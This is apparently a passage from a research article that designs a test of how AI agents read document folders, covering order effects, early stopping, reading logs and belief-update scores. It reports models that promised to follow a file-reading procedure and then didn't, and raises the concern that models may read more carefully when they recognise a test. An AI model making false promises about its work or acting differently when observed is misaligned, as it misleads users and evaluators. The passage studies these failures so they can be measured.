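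*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) found a similar problem in older models. Under the default instructions, six models told to open each file individually never did so. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and then didn't follow it. Nine people who saw only the models' text could not identify any of the 15 sessions that had followed the procedure. A model that opens fifty files in one batch breaks the instruction but may still have read them, so Shin's result is better evidence that models make false promises than that they leave files unread.

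A good log records which text reached the agent's context. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if at least one line found nowhere else had appeared in a tool's output, so a file name or an attempted command was not enough. This standard is lenient, since in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. The log should therefore also give the share of each document read and whether the decisive lines appeared in full. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all its lines had reached them and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

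Agents also read through tools and other agents. *Read Less, Solve More* (2026) separates the text that a tool processes from the text that the model sees. If a script scans the whole log and returns one line, the agent has read only that line. When an agent delegates reading to a second agent, Smyth and colleagues count what either agent read toward the whole run. For this test, recording each agent's reading separately would be better, since the main agent may have seen only a summary of the log.

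### Scoring the runs

#### Order flips

The first measure is how often the verdict changes because of order, beyond the changes that happen anyway:

excess order flip rate = flip rate between two orders − flip rate between identical reruns

Suppose the verdicts differ between the two orders in 36 of 200 folders (18%) and between identical reruns in 10 of 200 (5%). The excess is 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 19 points if we treat the two rates as independent. With only 50 folders and the same rates, the interval would be about 1 to 25 points, so a small test could easily miss a real effect.

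The reruns must cover both orders. Suppose the agent blames the release with probability p in one order and q in the other, and otherwise clears it. Two runs in different orders then disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and two runs in the same order disagree with an average probability of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The first probability exceeds the second by (p − q)². If an agent blames the release 60% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, its runs disagree only 4 percentage points more often across orders than within the same order. A laboratory would have to run each order several times to detect shifts like this in close cases.

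Comparing overall accuracy can completely hide changes in individual answers. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) had agents look for a particular scientific paper and tested a rule that made them look inside a candidate paper before searching again or answering. Accuracy was 24.6% with and without the rule, but 60 of the 540 questions went from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong. Without repeat runs under the same conditions, nobody can tell how many of those 120 changes came from the rule rather than chance.

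#### Answering too early or too late

The rate of premature commitment is the share of runs in which the agent gives its final answer before the sufficiency point. It doesn't count agents that keep reading after they have decided, but testers can identify these agents because they will give the same verdict on both folders in a pair.

Alyobi, Eltahir and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows When to Stop*, define two measures of waiting that suit this test. Let e be the place of the document that completes the evidence, s the place where the agent stops, and T the number of documents. Over-reading is the average of s − e over the runs that did not stop too early. The share of possible savings that the agent captures is:

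savings captured = Σ (T − s, or 0 if the agent stopped before e) / Σ (T − e)

Suppose an agent does two runs of eight documents each, and it needs one of the documents, a log, to answer the question. In the first run, the log is second and the agent stops after the fourth document, so it reads two more documents than it needs. In the second, the log is seventh and the agent stops after the second document, so half of its runs are premature. The agent could have skipped seven documents without missing the log, six in the first run and one in the second. It gets credit for the four it skipped in the first run, which is 57% of the seven. It gets no credit for the six it skipped in the second run, because it guessed the answer without reading the log.

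That last rule matters because guessing can look efficient. When Alyobi and colleagues stopped a large Qwen model at random points in texts with one hidden fact, it used 41% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%. Their method asks the model for a trial answer after each chunk of text and stops once the answer is stable and the model's confidence reaches 99.5%. With a smaller Qwen model, this method stopped before reaching the fact on 1.6% of questions. Asking the model instead how sure it was that it had read enough led to early stops on 8.4%.

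The laboratory should also compare the agent's average stopping point when the log is the second document with its average when the log is the seventh. An agent that always stops after five documents isn't responding to the evidence. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* reports that giving Qwen3-8B permission to answer made it stop earlier, regardless of what it had found. A change in the average stopping point can therefore look like better judgment even when the agent's decision to stop still doesn't depend on the evidence.

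Some researchers count a search as needless if the agent could already have answered correctly. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026), 27.3% of an agent's searches were needless by this measure, and on 10 of 200 questions further searching replaced a right answer with a wrong one. But the agent could answer 18.5% of the questions correctly without searching, from memory or by luck. Similarly, in a folder where the release really was to blame, an agent could be right after one document without having enough evidence.

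Whether waiting is needless also depends on the task. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the concept of over-searching is less meaningful in legal research, which demands exhaustive coverage. If an agent is told to read all eight documents, it is following instructions when it reads the eighth, so the laboratory should score those runs separately from runs in which the agent may stop early.

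#### Accuracy and cost

If a folder contains enough evidence to settle the question, leaving it unanswered should count as a failure in the final accuracy score. The test also needs some folders that contain an unrelated server's log, where the right answer is that the evidence doesn't show the cause.

The amount of reading is the total number of tokens the model processes in a run, including any checks. If an agent sends its whole record with every call, a long document adds more tokens the earlier the agent opens it. *Read Less, Solve More* reports that the passages supporting an answer made up a median of 3.17% of the text in one collection of long documents. The possible reduction in reading is therefore large, although this figure leaves out the reading needed to find those passages.

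### The Martingale Score

The measures so far need folders with known answers. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose one that doesn't. For a rational reasoner, expected rises and falls in confidence balance out, so current belief should not predict the next change. To test this, they take many questions and fit a straight line:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

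The score M is the estimated slope β₁. With b for the prior belief and Δb for the change:

M = Σ (Δb − average Δb)(b − average b) / Σ (b − average b)²

The numerator measures whether the change in belief rises with the prior belief. If the expected change is zero at every prior belief, the expected slope, M, is also zero. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, if priors of 20%, 50% and 80% change by −3, 0 and +3 points, M is 0.1.

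The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and three types of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and question type. The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for papers. In forecasting, set-ups with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions.

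Instructions made little difference to the average score. Across all set-ups, it was 0.072 when the prompt told the model to question its own opinion, 0.075 with no such prompt, and 0.082 when the prompt told the model to argue only for its existing view. The three negative scores in step-by-step reasoning all came from that last prompt, on the paper questions, where entrenchment should have been strongest. So the score doesn't always measure what it is meant to.

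For the folder test, the prior could be the probability an agent states after the fourth document and the later belief the one it states at the end. There are several problems with this:

- An agent that never changes its mind gets a perfect score. If every change is zero, M is zero, even if the agent ignored every log.
- The paired folders would distort the score. In them, the release is to blame half the time whatever the early documents suggest. An agent that reasonably trusts those documents will see its high beliefs fall and its low ones rise, which makes M negative. The laboratory would need a separate sample in which early clues are as reliable as in real incidents.
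- Random error in the stated prior also lowers M, because the same error enters the change with the opposite sign. If such error makes up a tenth of the variation in the priors and is unrelated to any error in the later belief, M falls by about 0.1, as much as the effects He and colleagues found.

He and colleagues also studied the models' reasoning rather than their response to new documents. To estimate the models' beliefs, they had GPT-4o read that reasoning and give its own probability after each step. GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with two people's ratings, but partly measure how convincing the text was to GPT-4o.

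### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, check whether a model's beliefs move in step with the strength of the evidence. On a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule requires the change in the odds to equal the likelihood ratio. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over many cases:

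BCC = correlation of log(likelihood ratio) with log(odds after) − log(odds before)

In one case, the model has to predict whether a person's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, given the person's remark that they prefer reading "social observers". The researchers measure how much more probability the model assigns to this remark when it comes from an Austen reader than when it comes from a Shakespeare reader. They then measure how far the remark shifts the model's prediction towards Austen.

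Across 6,460 such combinations, larger models did better. The coefficient was 0.66 for a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. All the models tested were base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and none had more than about 15 billion parameters.

Updates can be too small even when the correlation is high. Every model updated its beliefs less than it should have, and the slope for the larger Llama model was 0.46 instead of 1. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the release is to blame, then opens a log whose likelihood ratio is 1/40. If the agent always moves 30% as far as it should on the logarithmic scale, its correlation coefficient is 1. But its estimate falls only to 57%, so it still blames the release. A laboratory should therefore report the slope as well. The original coefficient also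 uses the model's own likelihood ratios, so a model that consistently misjudges what logs imply can score well.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) avoided that problem by using games in which they could calculate the correct ratios. They tested three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters and measured the models' beliefs from both statements and activations. Coherence declined as the games went on. For beliefs read from activations, the coefficient fell below half its initial value by the tenth round of a simple repeated game, and the updates became too small. If the same happens with documents, a log would change an agent's beliefs less when it arrives late than when it arrives near the start, which the early-log run could test.

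### How the test could mislead

An agent is sometimes right to change its verdict when the same material appears in a different order. The order of messages in an undated thread is evidence, so these threads belong in a separate set where the agent loses points if it doesn't change its verdict. In the main set, the prompt should explain that the software chose the order at random, so the order carries no information.

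Asking an agent what it believes can change what it believes. The required interim answer is one of the test's variables, so it stays in the agent's prompt. Any other question that forces an answer should go to a copy of the run, so that it doesn't affect the original. Even then, the reply may be only a placeholder and not a belief the agent holds.

Consistency is easy to mistake for good judgment. An agent that always blames the release never flips, always matches its reruns, and can have a Martingale Score of zero. The simplest safeguard is to report how often the tested agent gets both folders in a pair right, since one that always blames the release would score 0%.

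An agent can also open the log without using it. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) studied stored notes that memory systems supplied to coding agents in 8,000 runs. Another model compared each note with what the agent could already see, then checked the agent's later actions for signs of the note's influence. Depending on the memory system, 51% to 80% of the relevant notes went unused. The comparison matters because an agent that acts in line with a note may have planned to do so anyway.

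The folder test has simpler checks. After the agent gives its final answer, the laboratory can ask a copy of it what time the errors began. If the copy replies 13:40 but the agent blamed the release, the agent had the fact and failed to apply it. The laboratory can also give everything the agent read to a second model, much as Shao and colleagues did when they had one search agent answer from another's evidence. If the second model answers correctly, the first agent had read enough but judged badly.

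Finally, a model may recognise the test and read more carefully than it would at work. Two hundred incidents, each with a suspicious release and a revealing log, would look artificial, so each run should start without memory of earlier ones, and names, layouts and causes should vary. Smyth and colleagues used neutral requests and ran the leading commercial models in the software that customers use. A laboratory could also calculate the same reading measures from logs of real work. If agents skip far more files there than in the test, the test overstates how carefully they read at work.

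### What existing benchmarks cover

The closest benchmark of exhaustive reading is OverclaimBench, by Smyth and colleagues. It already has reading logs and planted evidence, and agents that touched every file still missed 32.4% of the planted defects. But it doesn't vary the order of the files or require interim answers. The researchers made its five scenarios deliberately demanding and designed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, so the 67.9% figure may not apply to an ordinary folder.

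*ContextBench* (2026) is a similar test for programming, with 1,136 tasks in which experts marked the code needed for a repair. It logs the files, functions and lines that an agent inspects. Five agents using GPT-5 each found 61% to 73% of the necessary files on average. They often inspected the right code but then failed to use it in the repair.

Two benchmarks measure how much evidence an agent has when it acts. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) calculates the share of useful facts that a web agent has seen by the time it commits. Its list of facts is deliberately generous, and an agent can succeed without seeing them all. *DeputyBench* likewise doesn't count low coverage as a failure in itself, because one valid reason to refuse a request makes the remaining checks unnecessary. For the same reason, an agent that clears the release after reading two decisive documents should not lose accuracy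 points for leaving six unread.

*CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in online stores that steer them towards certain products. In its hard version, the best product lies deep in the listings. In all 50 of its failed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought an acceptable but worse product. This is good evidence of early stopping when somebody else controls the order of the listings, but the task involves choosing products rather than weighing conflicting documents.

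The table shows the work that comes closest to each part of the proposed test.

| Part of the test | Closest existing work |
|---|---|
| Which files the agent read, and how much of them | Smyth and colleagues; *ContextBench* |
| Evidence seen before the agent acts | *DeputyBench*; *Where Did It Go Wrong?* |
| Answers before or after the sufficiency point | Feng and colleagues; Alyobi and colleagues |
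| Order of the documents | Feng and colleagues |
| Place of the decisive evidence | Alyobi and colleagues; *CAVEAT* |
| When the question appears | Fang and colleagues |
| Required interim answer | Bessis and colleagues |

None of these combines a reading log with all four variations. The most practical start is probably to add paired folders and identical reruns to OverclaimBench's logging, which already works with several companies' agent software. These additions would let a laboratory separate order effects from chance and detect agents that read the decisive document without responding to it.
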